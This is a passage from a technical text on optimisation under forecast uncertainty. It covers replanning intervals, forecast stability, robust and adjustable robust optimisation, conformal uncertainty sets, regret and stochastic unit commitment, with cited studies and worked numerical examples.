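The cost of a frozen period is just as hard to generalise. Fildes and Kingsman tried freezing two, five and seven periods. Shorter frozen periods were cheaper, but the average cost changed by only about 1 per cent. This probably understates the cost of reacting late. In one of their two demand patterns, a forecast for the next period was no more accurate than one for seven periods ahead, so waiting did not improve the forecast. In the other, recent information did help, but Fildes and Kingsman set the forecast error to the same level for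 every length of frozen period. A firm whose forecasts improve sharply as the date approaches would lose more by freezing its plan.

### Replanning less often

A planner can also keep the model unchanged and solve it less often. Suppose it costs $12 to replan, mostly in staff time. A fresh plan loses nothing in its first hour, but because the forecast ages, it loses $1.50 in the second hour, $3 in the third and so on. If the planner replans every v hours, the average cost per hour is

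12/v + 0.75(v − 1).

That is $12 when replanning every hour, $5.25 every four hours and $9.25 every twelve. Four hours is the best interval here, but the schedule may then take up to four hours to respond to news.

Genov, Ruddick and colleagues (2024), in *Predict. Optimize. Revise. On Forecast and Policy Stability in Energy Management Systems*, derive a similar trade-off for systems with switching costs, which are the costs of moving from one action to another. If a planner commits to v steps at a time, then over T steps

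average cost ≤ cost with perfect foresight + 2TβD/v + 2GTε(v).

Here β is the cost per unit of change, D limits how far apart two actions can be, G measures how strongly forecast errors affect the cost, and ε(v) is the size of the forecast errors over the commitment. A longer commitment reduces the switching term but usually increases the error term, because distant hours are harder to predict. If forecasts are equally accurate for every hour ahead, the longest commitment gives the lowest bound. The formula only bounds the cost, so the v that minimises the bound may not minimise the actual cost.

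Genov and colleagues then tested different commitments on data from the CityLearn 2022 competition, in which entrants scheduled batteries for a group of buildings over a year. Each forecast covered the next 24 hours. The score averaged electricity cost, carbon emissions and a measure of grid strain, each relative to its value without batteries. Lower scores are better.

| Replan and update the forecast every | Point forecasts | Sets of scenarios |
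|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.899 | 0.875 |
| 3 hours | 0.904 | 0.873 |
| 6 hours | 0.906 | 0.876 |
| 12 hours | 0.908 | 0.879 |

Hourly replanning was best with point forecasts, while keeping each plan for three hours was best with scenarios, but only by 0.002. Planning over scenarios made much more difference than the choice of interval. Genov and colleagues suggest that a plan suited to several scenarios loses less performance as the forecast gets older. In another test, on buildings whose data had trained the forecasting model, hourly replanning was best for both kinds of forecast.

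Solving the model more often than the forecast changed did not help. With a point forecast updated every 12 hours, the score was 0.917 when the planner solved the model every hour and 0.908 when it did so every 12 hours.

The switching cost in this experiment is a penalty on changes in the buildings' total load from one hour to the next. It doesn't account for disruption to people, since a battery can be rescheduled without disturbing anyone. For a depot that has to call drivers back, the best interval could be much longer.

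Genov and colleagues also suggest that stable forecasts can reduce switching costs, but their comparison cannot isolate this effect. Among the point forecasts, larger revisions were associated with lower costs, even when switching costs were included (correlation −0.62). More frequent updates made the forecasts both less stable and more accurate, and the gain in accuracy may have hidden any harm from the instability.

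### Two forecasters with equal accuracy

Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, use two hypothetical forecasters to distinguish stability from accuracy. Each predicts demand for a perishable product three times, and actual demand averages 20 units. When both first forecasts are 4 units too high on average, the stable forecaster's next two are 2 and then 1 too high, while the jumpy forecaster's are 2 too low and then 1 too high. The two are equally accurate at every stage, but the jumpy forecaster's revisions are three times as large.

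A seller can order after each forecast, but later changes cost more. Extra units carry a surcharge of 20 to 30 per cent at the second date and twice that at the third. Cancelling a unit costs 30 to 50 per cent of its original price at the second date and twice as much at the third. Van Belle and colleagues simulated 10,000 selling periods with three ordering rules.

| Selling price | Ordering rule | Average profit, jumpy forecasts | Average profit, stable forecasts |
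|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most profitable quantity at each date | 162.46 | 163.81 |
| 10 | Median forecast until the last date | 162.40 | 164.41 |
| 10 | Wait for the last forecast | 150.67 | 150.67 |
| 5 | Most profitable quantity at each date | 63.61 | 64.96 |
| 5 | Median forecast until the last date | 63.21 | 65.39 |
| 5 | Wait for the last forecast | 52.26 | 52.26 |

Stable forecasts raised profit by 0.8 to 3.5 per cent when the seller ordered early. They made no difference when the seller waited, because the last stable and unstable forecasts were equally good. But waiting reduced profit far more than instability did. At a price of 10, a seller with unstable forecasts earned about 7 per cent less by waiting than by ordering the most profitable quantity at each date. At a price of 5, the seller earned about 18 per cent less.

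The experiment shows that instability can be costly even when accuracy is the same, but its forecast errors are unusually easy to predict. A seller who had studied past revisions would know that the stable forecast is still 2 units too high after it falls by 2, and that the jumpy forecast is 2 units too low after it falls by 6. Correcting for these patterns would remove most of the difference between the two forecasts. Good forecasts don't have such patterns, because a forecaster who expects to lower a forecast next week should lower it now.

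Smoothing a forecast creates this kind of pattern. Van Belle and colleagues recall a forecaster who told the economist William Nordhaus that "a more accurate but jumpy forecast would drive his customers crazy". In the shop's example, a forecaster who moves only a quarter of the way towards each new estimate would raise the third demand from 39 to 39.5, and the order of 149 units would hardly change. But if demand rises permanently from 40 to 80, the same forecaster will announce 50, then 57.5, then about 63, which is still about 17 units too low.

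Van Belle and colleagues propose a more selective method, which trains a neural network to make accurate probabilistic forecasts and penalises differences between successive forecasts of the same period. The user can apply the penalty mainly to the upper quantiles, which determine safety stock, and let the rest of the distribution change more freely. On two datasets, the method made forecasts more stable without much loss of accuracy. The profits in the table come from the invented forecasters, so they do not measure what a firm would gain from this method.

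### When a hospital has to change the plan

Sometimes the old schedule becomes infeasible and has to change. Smet, Doneda and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy versus rescheduling flexibility in elective surgery management*, studied a hospital that schedules operations every Friday for the following week, using predictions of how long each patient will need a bed. On weekdays, the hospital repairs the schedule if longer stays than predicted would make a ward overflow. The repair model makes as few changes as possible and penalises cancelling an operation much more heavily than any other change.

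Smet and colleagues used records from Belgium's largest university hospital to create five test cases, each covering eight weeks and three surgical disciplines. They simulated predictions by adding random errors to the true lengths of stay. The average error ranged from 3 days too short to 3 days too long, and the standard deviation from 0 to 5 days. They compared four ways to repair a schedule: postponing admissions, admitting patients to a different ward, transferring patients already in hospital, and combining all three.

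With unbiased predictions, smaller errors gave better schedules and fewer cancellations, but the harm levelled off as the errors grew. Cancellations also depended on how freely the hospital could repair the schedule. Postponement alone led to the most cancellations, because it pushed some patients past the end of the planning period. The combined policy led to the fewest, but it changed arrangements for the largest number of patients whose operations went ahead. A rule that minimised changes of every kind would therefore have spared some patients a change of ward but led to the cancellation of other patients' operations.

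When predictions contained random errors, actual occupancy was about 5 per cent below the planned level, or about 7 per cent if the hospital could only postpone admissions. Smet and colleagues found that better predictions would barely improve occupancy unless the standard deviation of the error fell below 3 days. One published model they cite, for general inpatients, has a root mean squared error of 3.1 days. A hospital with a similar model might gain more from making its wards interchangeable than from a small improvement in accuracy.

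Overestimating patients' stays also stabilised the schedule. If every prediction was too long by the same number of days, the hospital never had to change the schedule, but beds stood empty and the waiting list grew. Predictions that were too short led to a shorter waiting list but more cancellations.

These comparisons leave out some of the drawbacks of flexibility. The repair model gives equal weight to a postponement, a change of ward before admission and a transfer during recovery. A transfer requires work from staff on two wards and is uncomfortable for the patient, while a postponement is almost no burden to the hospital but may harm the patient's health. A hospital that weighted these changes differently could reasonably choose a different policy.

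## Robust optimisation

Robust optimisation builds a safety margin into the model. The planner specifies the uncertainty set U, which contains the values that the unknown quantities might take. The solver then finds the cheapest plan that satisfies every constraint for every value in U. By contrast, a depot that keeps 10 kW of its limit free, or a shop that holds safety stock, picks its margin by hand and then plans as if the forecast were exact.

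This new problem is the robust counterpart of the original one:

minimise t over all plans x and numbers t, subject to f(x, c) ≤ t and x in F(c) for every c in U.

The plan's worst-case cost is t. If the true values lie in U, the plan is feasible and costs no more than t. Its regret may still be large, because a cautious plan can cost much more than the best plan for the values that actually occur. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proposed the method for hard constraints. It requires no probabilities, only a choice of which values to guard against.

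### Three sets for one constraint

A set such as "every weight between 18 and 22 kilograms" contains infinitely many values, but a solver only has to check the worst one. Take the constraint

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b,

where b is exact and each coefficient aⱼ has a forecast value āⱼ that may be wrong by up to δⱼ. A plan satisfies the constraint for every value in U if the largest possible left-hand side is at most b. That maximum depends on the shape of U.

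With interval uncertainty, every coefficient can take its worst value at once. An error of δⱼ then adds up to δⱼ|xⱼ|, and the constraint becomes

Σ āⱼxⱼ + Σ δⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

Modellers can replace the absolute values with extra linear constraints, so the robust counterpart of a linear program is another linear program. A. L. Soyster studied this case in 1973.

With ellipsoidal uncertainty, one coefficient may be far off or many may be slightly off, but they can't all be at their worst together. The errors eⱼ must satisfy Σ(eⱼ/δⱼ)² ≤ Ω², where the planner chooses Ω. The constraint becomes

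Σ āⱼxⱼ + Ω √(Σ δⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b.

The square root turns a linear program into a conic quadratic program, which is still convex. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point out that interior-point methods can solve very large conic quadratic programs.

With budgeted uncertainty, at most Γ coefficients take their worst values and the rest equal their forecasts. Alghouass, Balkanski and colleagues (2026), in *A Consistency–Robustness Framework for Robust Optimization*, credit this set to Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, who published it in 2004. The constraint is

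Σ āⱼxⱼ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of δⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b.

A budget Γ of zero gives the original constraint, and a budget of n gives Soyster's. Γ need not be a whole number. If it is 2.5, the two largest values count in full and the third-largest counts half.

Which values are largest depends on the plan, so the extra term doesn't look linear. But it equals the smallest value, over all z ≥ 0, of

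Γz + Σ max(δⱼ|xⱼ| − z, 0).

If the values are 5, 3, 2 and 1 and Γ is 2, then z = 3 gives 6 + 2 = 8, which is the sum of the two largest values, 5 + 3. The solver can choose z along with the plan, so a linear program remains linear and a mixed-integer linear program remains mixed-integer linear. An ellipsoid would add a square root to the mixed-integer program.

The following example shows how much each set reduces a carrier's earnings. A lorry can carry 4,000 kg, and the available parcels weigh 20 kg each, give or take 2 kg. The carrier earns the same for every parcel. In the last column, each parcel is equally likely to weigh 18 or 22 kg, independently of the others.

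| Protection | Parcels loaded | Loss of revenue | Chance of overloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | none | 47% |
| Budget, Γ = 33.9 | 196 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 3.03 | 195 | 2.5% | 0.02% |
| Interval | 181 | 9.5% | 0% |

The loss of revenue is the price of robustness, the amount by which protection worsens the objective when the forecast is right. Interval protection loses nearly five times as much revenue as the budget set, and its only added benefit is to remove a 0.2 per cent risk. The small difference between the budget set and the ellipsoid is weak evidence about the effect of their shapes, because the usual formula for the ellipsoid is more conservative, even though both parameters were chosen to keep the risk below 1 per cent.

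### How large the budget has to be

The budget of 33.9 comes from a calculation like one for coin tosses. With 200 parcels that each weigh 18 or 22 kg, it leaves room for 67.8 kg of excess weight. The load is too heavy only if heavy parcels outnumber light ones by at least 34. This requires at least 117 heavy parcels, which has a probability of just under 1 per cent. The 1 per cent limit also holds for other independent, symmetric errors within the stated ranges, and for errors of different sizes.

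With only five uncertain coefficients, all five errors go the wrong way with probability 1/32, or about 3 per cent. Any budget below five would leave the constraint broken in that case, so a planner who wants a risk below 1 per cent must guard against all five. In general, a budget of about

Γ = 1 + 2.33√n

is enough for 1 per cent, up to a maximum of n. That is 17 per cent of the coefficients when n is 200 and 5 per cent when n is 2,000. Budgets therefore save most in constraints with many small uncertain terms, and nothing in constraints with a few large ones.

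All of this assumes that the errors are independent. If a faulty scale weighed all 196 parcels, every weight would be wrong by the same amount, anywhere from 2 kg too low to 2 kg too high. The lorry would be overloaded whenever the scale read more than about 0.4 kg too low, and the risk would rise from 0.2 per cent to about 40 per cent. Similarly, a forecaster who misjudges the weather introduces a shared error into every hour of the day's forecast.

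An ellipsoidal set can allow for errors that move together if the planner knows the covariance matrix V of the coefficients. The 2002 survey by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski gives the margin as Ω√(x′Vx), which grows when errors move together. But the planner must then also estimate V, which has many entries. The interval set does not need V, because it already allows for every coefficient taking its worst value at once.

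### What the antenna shows about the sets

The interval and ellipsoidal sets gave fairly similar results in the NETLIB tests, but their results differed more clearly for the antenna with 40 rings. The table gives the largest unwanted signal for three designs, and shows the range over 100 trials for the cases with errors. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski built both robust designs to withstand errors of 0.1 per cent.

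| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Interval | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

Both robust designs barely changed when the errors were 20 times larger than planned. At that size, the interval design still met its constraint on the main signal, while the ellipsoidal design violated it by up to 0.009. In exchange, the ellipsoidal design's unwanted signal was about 40 per cent lower than the interval design's.

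These are implementation errors, not forecast errors. The engineer knows the right weight for each ring, but the finished device differs slightly from the design. Mathematically, a ring weight that is 0.1 per cent too high has the same effect as coefficients that are 0.1 per cent too high, so the same robust counterpart applies. But the trials used independent errors within a known range, and a forecaster can seldom assume independence or a known range. The antenna example is therefore good evidence of how much performance is lost under each uncertainty set compared with the others, but only weak evidence of how well the sets protect a plan built on a forecast.

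### Decisions that can wait

A fixed robust plan can be impossible even when a good response exists for every outcome. Suppose a firm has two depots, each with a limit of 100 kW, and its vans need 80 kW in total. The other load at each depot will be between 40 and 80 kW, but the two loads always add up to 120 kW, so the depots together always have exactly 80 kW to spare. If the firm must divide the vans before it knows the loads, it can safely send only 20 kW of charging to each depot, so no robust plan exists. If it can wait until it knows the loads, it can give each depot whatever is spare there.

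Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an algebraic example of the same problem. The robust counterpart treats each constraint separately, so it ignores that a high load at one depot implies a low load at the other. They also prove that this problem can't occur if the errors in different constraints vary independently and the feasible plans are bounded. The robust plan then costs no more than the best plan for the worst single case. In the depot example, independence would mean that both loads could reach 80 kW, and then even a perfectly informed firm couldn't charge all its vans.

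Adjustable robust optimisation divides the decisions into those the planner must make now, x, and those that can wait until the uncertain values d are known, y:

minimise over x [cost of x + maximum over d in U of (minimum over y of the cost of y)].

Electricity grids need this structure, because no fixed output can match several possible demands. In the unit commitment problem, an operator decides which power plants to start, often a day ahead, and sets their output later. Suppose the plants already running can supply up to 1,000 MW during tomorrow's four-hour peak. Demand is forecast to be 1,000 MW but could reach 1,100 MW. A slow plant can supply the extra 100 MW at $30 per MWh, but the operator must start it today, which costs $2,000. A fast plant needs no notice but costs $100 per MWh.

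| Decision today | Extra cost at 1,000 MW | Extra cost at 1,100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Start the slow plant | $2,000 | $14,000 |
| Rely on the fast plant | $0 | $40,000 |

A model that treats the forecast as exact starts no plant. The robust model starts the slow plant, which limits the extra cost to $14,000. Starting it is also cheaper on average if the probability of high demand is above 1/14 (about 7 per cent). If high demand occurs on one day in 50, starting the slow plant costs an average of $2,240 a day, compared with $800 for relying on the fast one. The robust model starts the slow plant in both cases.

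Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem*, proposed a two-stage model of this kind that treats the net power entering the grid at each point of the network as uncertain. Three of them worked for ISO New England, which runs the grid in the north-eastern United States. In an account published by ESIG, an association of power-system specialists, the operator reports that the method improves reliability, saves sizable sums in dispatch costs and stays effective as uncertainty grows. The operator was implementing it in its "Do Not Exceed" work, which sets output limits for plants such as wind farms.

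One weakness of a two-stage model is that it lets the operator set the output for every hour after learning the whole day's demand. Suppose demand is 100 MW in the first hour and will be between 65 and 130 MW in the second. Plant A can change its output by at most 20 MW from one hour to the next, and plant B can supply anything from 0 to 20 MW. Plant A must produce at least 90 MW in the first hour to be able to meet a demand of 130 MW in the second, but at most 85 MW to be able to come down to 65 MW. The two-stage model can satisfy either demand because it sets the first hour's output using the second hour's demand. A real operator has to set the first hour's output before knowing that demand, so can't be sure of meeting it.

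In a multistage model, each decision depends only on what the operator knows at that point. Lorca, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem*, made such a model solvable by restricting later decisions to simplified affine policies, in which output is a straight-line function of the values observed so far. A more complicated rule might do better, but the solver would have far more possibilities to search. In tests that included a real power system with 2,736 connection points, the multistage model significantly outperformed deterministic and two-stage robust models on both cost and reliability, presumably because a plan that leaves room to adjust avoids expensive emergency measures.

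### Building the set from past forecast errors

In every example so far, somebody simply announced the uncertainty set. Conformal prediction derives it from a forecaster's record, and *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2021) brought the two methods together. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, set out the procedure. The planner takes n past cases that played no part in fitting the forecasting model and gives each a score for how far the outcome was from the forecast. For a coverage level α, such as 90 per cent, the threshold η is the score in position

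(n + 1)α, rounded up,

when the scores run from smallest to largest. The uncertainty set for a new forecast contains every outcome with a score of at most η.

A depot with 99 past days and a target of 90 per cent would use the 90th-smallest error. If that error is 8 kW and tomorrow's forecast load is 50 kW, the set runs from 42 to 58 kW. If tomorrow is a day like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls among the first 90 with a probability of 90 per cent. This works for any forecasting model, although a bad one produces a wide set. With only nine past days and a target of 95 per cent, the formula requires the tenth-smallest of nine errors, which does not exist, so the method cannot give a finite set.

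The score determines the shape of the uncertainty set. Scoring each day by its largest hourly error gives a box, and a score that uses the covariances gives an ellipsoid. Adding up the absolute errors gives a budget set, which limits the total error rather than the number of coefficients that differ from their forecasts. *Predict-then-Calibrate* (2023) builds boxes and ellipsoids for linear programs in this way, while *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) fits the shape to the decision.

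A plan that satisfies its constraints for every value in the set will satisfy them for the true values with a probability of at least α. The actual probability may be higher, since the plan may also satisfy them for some values outside the set. Simeone shows that worst-case planning is the right approach for a planner who wants the best result that can be guaranteed with a given probability. Such a planner loses nothing by using a set, as long as it is the best of those with the required coverage. Any other set with that coverage still gives a valid guarantee, but possibly a weak one.

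The 90 per cent coverage is an average over all days. If four days in five are calm and the set always covers them, it can fail on half of the stormy days and still reach its target. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that no useful method can guarantee 90 per cent coverage for every kind of day without further assumptions about the data. The figure is also an average over possible records of past days. With a record of 99 independent days, the actual coverage typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 percentage points.

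A more serious objection is that the set comes from the same forecast it is supposed to guard against. Conformal prediction bases the size of the set on past errors, so it corrects for a forecaster who is habitually inaccurate but not for a new kind of error. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally likely, and a fault at a forecasting company breaks that condition. On the day in 2025 when Australia's dispatch engine received forecasts of zero for plants that were running, a margin of 20 per cent of the forecast would also have been zero.

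A simulated knapsack problem by Zhao and colleagues suggests that protection reduces earnings only slightly when the condition roughly holds and the forecast is good. The task was to choose items of uncertain value within a budget. Planning directly on the forecast earned an average of 1,311. With 90 per cent coverage, robust plans earned 1,311 with the budget uncertainty set, 1,309 with the box and 1,293 with the ellipsoid, a loss of at most 1.4 per cent. An ellipsoid built without a forecast for the case at hand was so large that the robust plan chose no items and earned nothing. The forecast allowed smaller sets because they only had to cover the errors that remained.

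The other experiment used data from Dingdong Maicai, a Chinese online grocer. Each of 500 tests fixed a week of orders in advance for one product at one shop, with costs for purchases, leftover stock and shortages. At 90 per cent coverage, the best conformal plan cost 7.7 per cent less than planning on the forecast and 27 per cent less than a robust plan with a fixed ellipsoid. Of the three shapes, budget sets gave the lowest costs at every coverage level, while boxes became increasingly expensive at high coverage. Widening the set for products that looked harder to predict did not reliably help, possibly because the model of the forecast errors was inaccurate.

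The 7.7 per cent is probably too favourable. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the actual demand in each test by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.4, which raised demand by 10 per cent on average and so favoured any plan with extra stock. They also sized the sets using calibration cases from the same week as the tests, so if the forecaster misjudged that week as a whole, the calibration data already included the error. A real shop could calibrate only on earlier weeks.

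### Worst-case cost or worst-case regret

A planner can minimise the largest regret over the uncertainty set instead of the largest cost. The two aims can lead to different plans. In this example, the van depot can charge in hour 1 at a fixed price or in hour 2 at a price that depends on the wind.

| | Cost if windy | Cost if calm | Worst cost | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $10 |
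| Hour 2 | $10 | $22 | $22 | $2 |

A depot that minimises its worst-case cost picks hour 1, giving up a possible saving of $10 to avoid a possible loss of $2. One that minimises its worst-case regret picks hour 2. If the depot can split the session, putting five-sixths of it in hour 2 reduces the worst-case regret to $1.67. Minimising worst-case cost suits a depot that can't pay more than $20, while minimising worst-case regret suits one whose manager must later justify not picking the cheaper hour.

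Regret depends on options that nobody takes, so adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. If the depot could also choose a third hour, which costs $30 if it is windy and $8 if it is calm, the worst regrets would become $12 for hour 1, $14 for hour 2 and $20 for hour 3. The depot would now prefer hour 1 to hour 2, although the costs of both are unchanged. Regret is also usually harder to compute. Alghouass and colleagues note that when job lengths lie in intervals, a schedule's latest finishing time often occurs when every job takes its longest time, so much of the difficult research on such problems concerns regret.

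A large forecast error may cause no regret, because the best plan may stay the same. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Residuals*, therefore calibrate the set in units of regret. The obvious score, the regret of the forecast-based plan in each past case, gives a guarantee for that plan but can't help the planner choose a different one. If 90 per cent of past regrets were below $5, conformal prediction turns this almost directly into a guarantee for the next case. But the set would contain all prices at which the original plan has a regret of at most $5, including some at which any given alternative is extremely expensive.

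Their solution is to use SPO+, an upper bound on regret that Elmachtoub and Grigas devised for training forecasts. For a forecast-based plan x̂ and the best plan in hindsight x*, it satisfies

SPO+ ≥ regret of x̂ + 2 × (forecast cost of x* − forecast cost of x̂).

Suppose the calibrated threshold is η and every other corner of the feasible set has a forecast cost at least g higher than that of x̂. Then regret is at most η − 2g whenever x̂ is not the best plan. If g is greater than η/2, no other corner can be best for any prices in the uncertainty set, so the planner can keep x̂ without further calculation. For the depot whose two hours had forecast costs of $20 and $21, g is $1, so η would have to be below $2.

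When the gap is smaller, the method selects the plan with the lowest worst-case regret. On a knapsack problem that allowed fractions of items, this reduced the 95th percentile of regret by 9.1 per cent and the average of the worst 5 per cent by 13.1 per cent, compared with planning on the forecast. A version limited to corner plans changed just 10 per cent of the decisions. As in the depot's split session, much of the protection against regret comes from mixing plans.

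### When the worst case is too pessimistic

A robust plan gives the forecast no more weight than any other value in the set, so it can perform badly on ordinary days. In the Monash challenge, the team that guarded against its worst scenario had the highest cost on the shortlist, though it also had other handicaps. Alghouass and colleagues ask whether a plan can perform well both under the forecast and in the worst case. They study schedules that assign jobs to machines to finish the last job as early as possible. A schedule's consistency is its finishing time under the forecast job lengths, divided by the best possible time for those lengths. Its robustness is its worst-case finishing time, divided by that of the best robust schedule. The ideal value of each ratio is 1.

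For job lengths in intervals, they prove that a planner can choose any λ > 0 and obtain

consistency of at most 1 + 1/λ and robustness of at most 1 + λ.

The method starts from two schedules, a forecast schedule that is optimal for the forecast and a robust schedule that is optimal for the worst case. Each job has a forecast share, which is its forecast length divided by the best forecast finishing time, and a worst-case share, which is its longest possible length divided by the best worst-case finishing time. Jobs whose worst-case share is more than λ times their forecast share follow the robust schedule, and the rest follow the forecast schedule. On any machine, the forecast shares of the jobs from the forecast schedule add up to at most 1. The worst-case shares of the jobs from the robust schedule also add up to at most 1, so their forecast shares add up to less than 1/λ. Adding the two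 limits on forecast shares gives the bound on consistency, and the same argument with the roles reversed gives the bound on robustness.

With λ = 4, the schedule takes at most 25 per cent longer than necessary if the forecast is right, but up to five times as long as the best robust schedule in the worst case. These are limits for the least favourable problem, and most schedules should do better. No method, even a randomised one, can improve the trade-off by more than a constant factor.

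Whether such a guarantee exists depends on the machines and the uncertainty set. In the table, "yes" means a planner can keep both ratios below fixed numbers for every possible problem.

| Uncertainty set | Identical machines | Identical, but some jobs fit only some machines | Machines of different speeds | Job lengths unrelated across machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | yes | yes | yes | no |
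| Budget | yes | yes | no | no |
| Any set | yes | no | no | no |

An example with one job shows why the last column fails. Machine A is forecast to finish the job in 1 hour but might take 10,000, and machine B always takes 100. Choosing A is optimal if the forecast is right but takes 100 times longer than B in the worst case, while choosing B takes 100 times longer than necessary if the forecast is right. Both ratios can be made arbitrarily large by choosing larger numbers.

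Removing implausible values from the set can also reduce pessimism. Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, considers a company that wants to change the products in one of its shops. The shop's manager knows the customers, so the company thinks the current range is probably not far from the best. That belief can rule out some of the worst cases. In a simple version, the current range earns $21 per customer, and an unknown number θ between 0 and 1 describes customers' tastes. New range B would earn 24 − 6θ dollars per customer, and new range C would earn 20 + 15θ.

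Unless the company believes that no range could earn more than $25, B guarantees only $18 and C only $20, so the robust choice is to change nothing. But B does badly only when θ is high, and C would then earn up to $35, so the manager would have missed a far better range. If the company does hold this belief, θ can be at most 1/3, and B is certain to earn at least $22.

Sturt proves the most that such a belief can add to the guarantee when finding a policy's worst case is a convex problem. It is the difference between the best guarantee if the company must choose before learning θ, here $21, and the best guarantee if it could choose afterwards, here about $22.86. Where the two are equal, the belief adds nothing. People who hold such a belief can rarely put a number on it, so Sturt would show the company B's guarantee for every possible limit on what the best range could earn. If the belief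 is wrong, B may earn only $18.

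## Stochastic optimisation

Stochastic optimisation uses the probabilities from a probabilistic forecast, usually to find the plan with the lowest average cost. A robust model ignores these probabilities, so in the unit commitment example its plan started the slow power plant even if high demand occurred on only one day in 50.

### Deciding now and correcting later

Most such models have two stages, as in adjustable robust optimisation. The planner makes the first-stage decisions x now and chooses the recourse y after learning the uncertain values ξ. Fusco, Lodi and Marla (2026), in *Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees*, write the model as

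minimise cx + E[Q(x, ξ)] over all x in X,

where Q is the cost of the cheapest correction:

Q(x, ξ) = minimum of qy, subject to Wy = h(ξ) − Tx and y in Y.

Here c and q are the costs of the two stages, and h(ξ) are the requirements. The matrices T and W describe how much each stage contributes to meeting the requirements, so the recourse has to supply whatever the first stage leaves unmet. The problem of the firm that bought capacity before knowing demand has this form if the firm can cover a shortfall by hiring equipment at 50 a unit.

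The grid operator's first-stage decision is whether to start the slow plant today, for $2,000. If demand turns out to be high, the extra energy costs $12,000 from the slow plant or $40,000 from the fast one. With a 10 per cent chance of high demand, the average total cost is $3,200 if the operator starts the slow plant and $4,000 if it relies on the fast one.

The first-stage decision must be the same in every scenario, because the operator doesn't yet know which one will occur. Without that rule, the solver would start the slow plant only in scenarios with high demand. The average cost would then appear to be $1,400, which an operator could achieve only with a perfect forecast.

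### Sample average approximation

A realistic forecast has far too many possible outcomes for a solver to average over them all. Sample average approximation replaces them with a manageable number. The planner first draws K scenarios at random from the forecast. The solver then finds the plan that minimises

cx + (1/K) Σ Q(x, ξₖ),

in one joint problem with a single copy of x and a separate copy of the recourse for each scenario. Finally, the planner fixes x and calculates its average cost on fresh scenarios, since its cost on the original ones is biased downwards.

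With a 10 per cent chance of high demand, the operator should start the slow plant. The solver will start it only if demand is high in more than one in 14 of the scenarios it receives.

| Scenarios | Chance of the wrong decision | Average extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | $279 |
| 100 | 21% | $165 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about $1 |

Testing a plan can take even more scenarios than choosing one. If the operator tests both decisions on the same 100 fresh scenarios, the estimated difference in cost has a standard error of $840, which is larger than the true difference of $800. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of scenarios, so 10,000 scenarios would reduce it to $84. Testing takes much less computation than planning, because each scenario becomes a small separate problem once x is fixed.

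More scenarios are also necessary when there are more plans to choose from. Suppose some plans have no possible correction in some scenarios, and the planner wants to avoid any plan that fails more than 1 per cent of the time. Such a plan survives K random scenarios with a probability of at most 0.99ᴷ. With n plans, the chance that any bad one survives is therefore at most

n × 0.99ᴷ.

With 20 yes-or-no decisions, there are about a million possible plans (n), and about 1,840 scenarios keep that chance below 1 per cent. With 40 decisions, there are about a trillion plans, but 3,220 scenarios are enough. *On sample average approximation for two-stage stochastic programs without relatively complete recourse* (Chen and Luedtke, 2019) proves that the risk of choosing such a plan falls exponentially with the number of scenarios. Models of power grids usually avoid the problem by letting the operator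 cut off customers at a very high penalty.

Planners often increase the number of scenarios until the solution stabilises. *A Multi-stage Stochastic Programming Model for Adaptive Biomass Processing Operation under Uncertainty* (2021) describes such a test, with 500 to 1,500 scenarios for its two-stage model. The resulting plans were then tested on 500 new scenarios.

### What more scenarios cost

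Fusco and colleagues measured solution times for unit commitment on standard test networks. The table shows the times for the largest network, which has 118 buses (connection points).

| Scenarios | Joint problem solved directly | Classical decomposition | Learned estimate with exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 151 seconds | 139 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 50 | 843 seconds | 181 seconds | 9 seconds |
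| 100 | 3,019 seconds | 411 seconds | 5 seconds |

Solving the problem directly took 20 times as long with ten times as many scenarios. Decomposition saves time by alternating between a problem that chooses x and separate problems that calculate the recourse cost in each scenario. The fastest method, which Fusco and colleagues propose, starts from a neural network's estimate of the average recourse cost. It then corrects the estimate by solving the exact recourse problems until it can prove that no better plan exists for those scenarios. The proof doesn't account for the error from using only 100 scenarios. Preparing the network for this grid also took about 48 hours.

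When the operator could also start fast plants after learning demand, the recourse included yes-or-no decisions, and decomposition did not finish within its limit of 100 rounds on any network. With 100 scenarios on the largest network, the direct method took 3,876 seconds and the new method took 18.

Another way to save time is to choose a few representative scenarios. Werner, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Reduction for the Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problem*, measured the similarity of two scenarios by the regret from preparing for one when the other occurs. Their algorithm first picks the scenario with the lowest average regret, then adds others one at a time. It adds each rejected scenario's probability to that of the closest selected scenario.

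On a 24-bus network with six wind farms, five scenarios chosen this way often gave a plan that cost about 2 per cent more than the best plan for all 200. A single scenario often gave a plan within about 10 per cent of the best. But calculating the regrets meant solving 200 integer programs, one for each scenario. A simpler method, which compares scenarios by what the expected-value plan would cost in them, took less than 1 per cent of the computing effort. It was less accurate with very few scenarios, but with about 25 or more, all the methods gave good plans for most samples.

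### Why hours and places belong together

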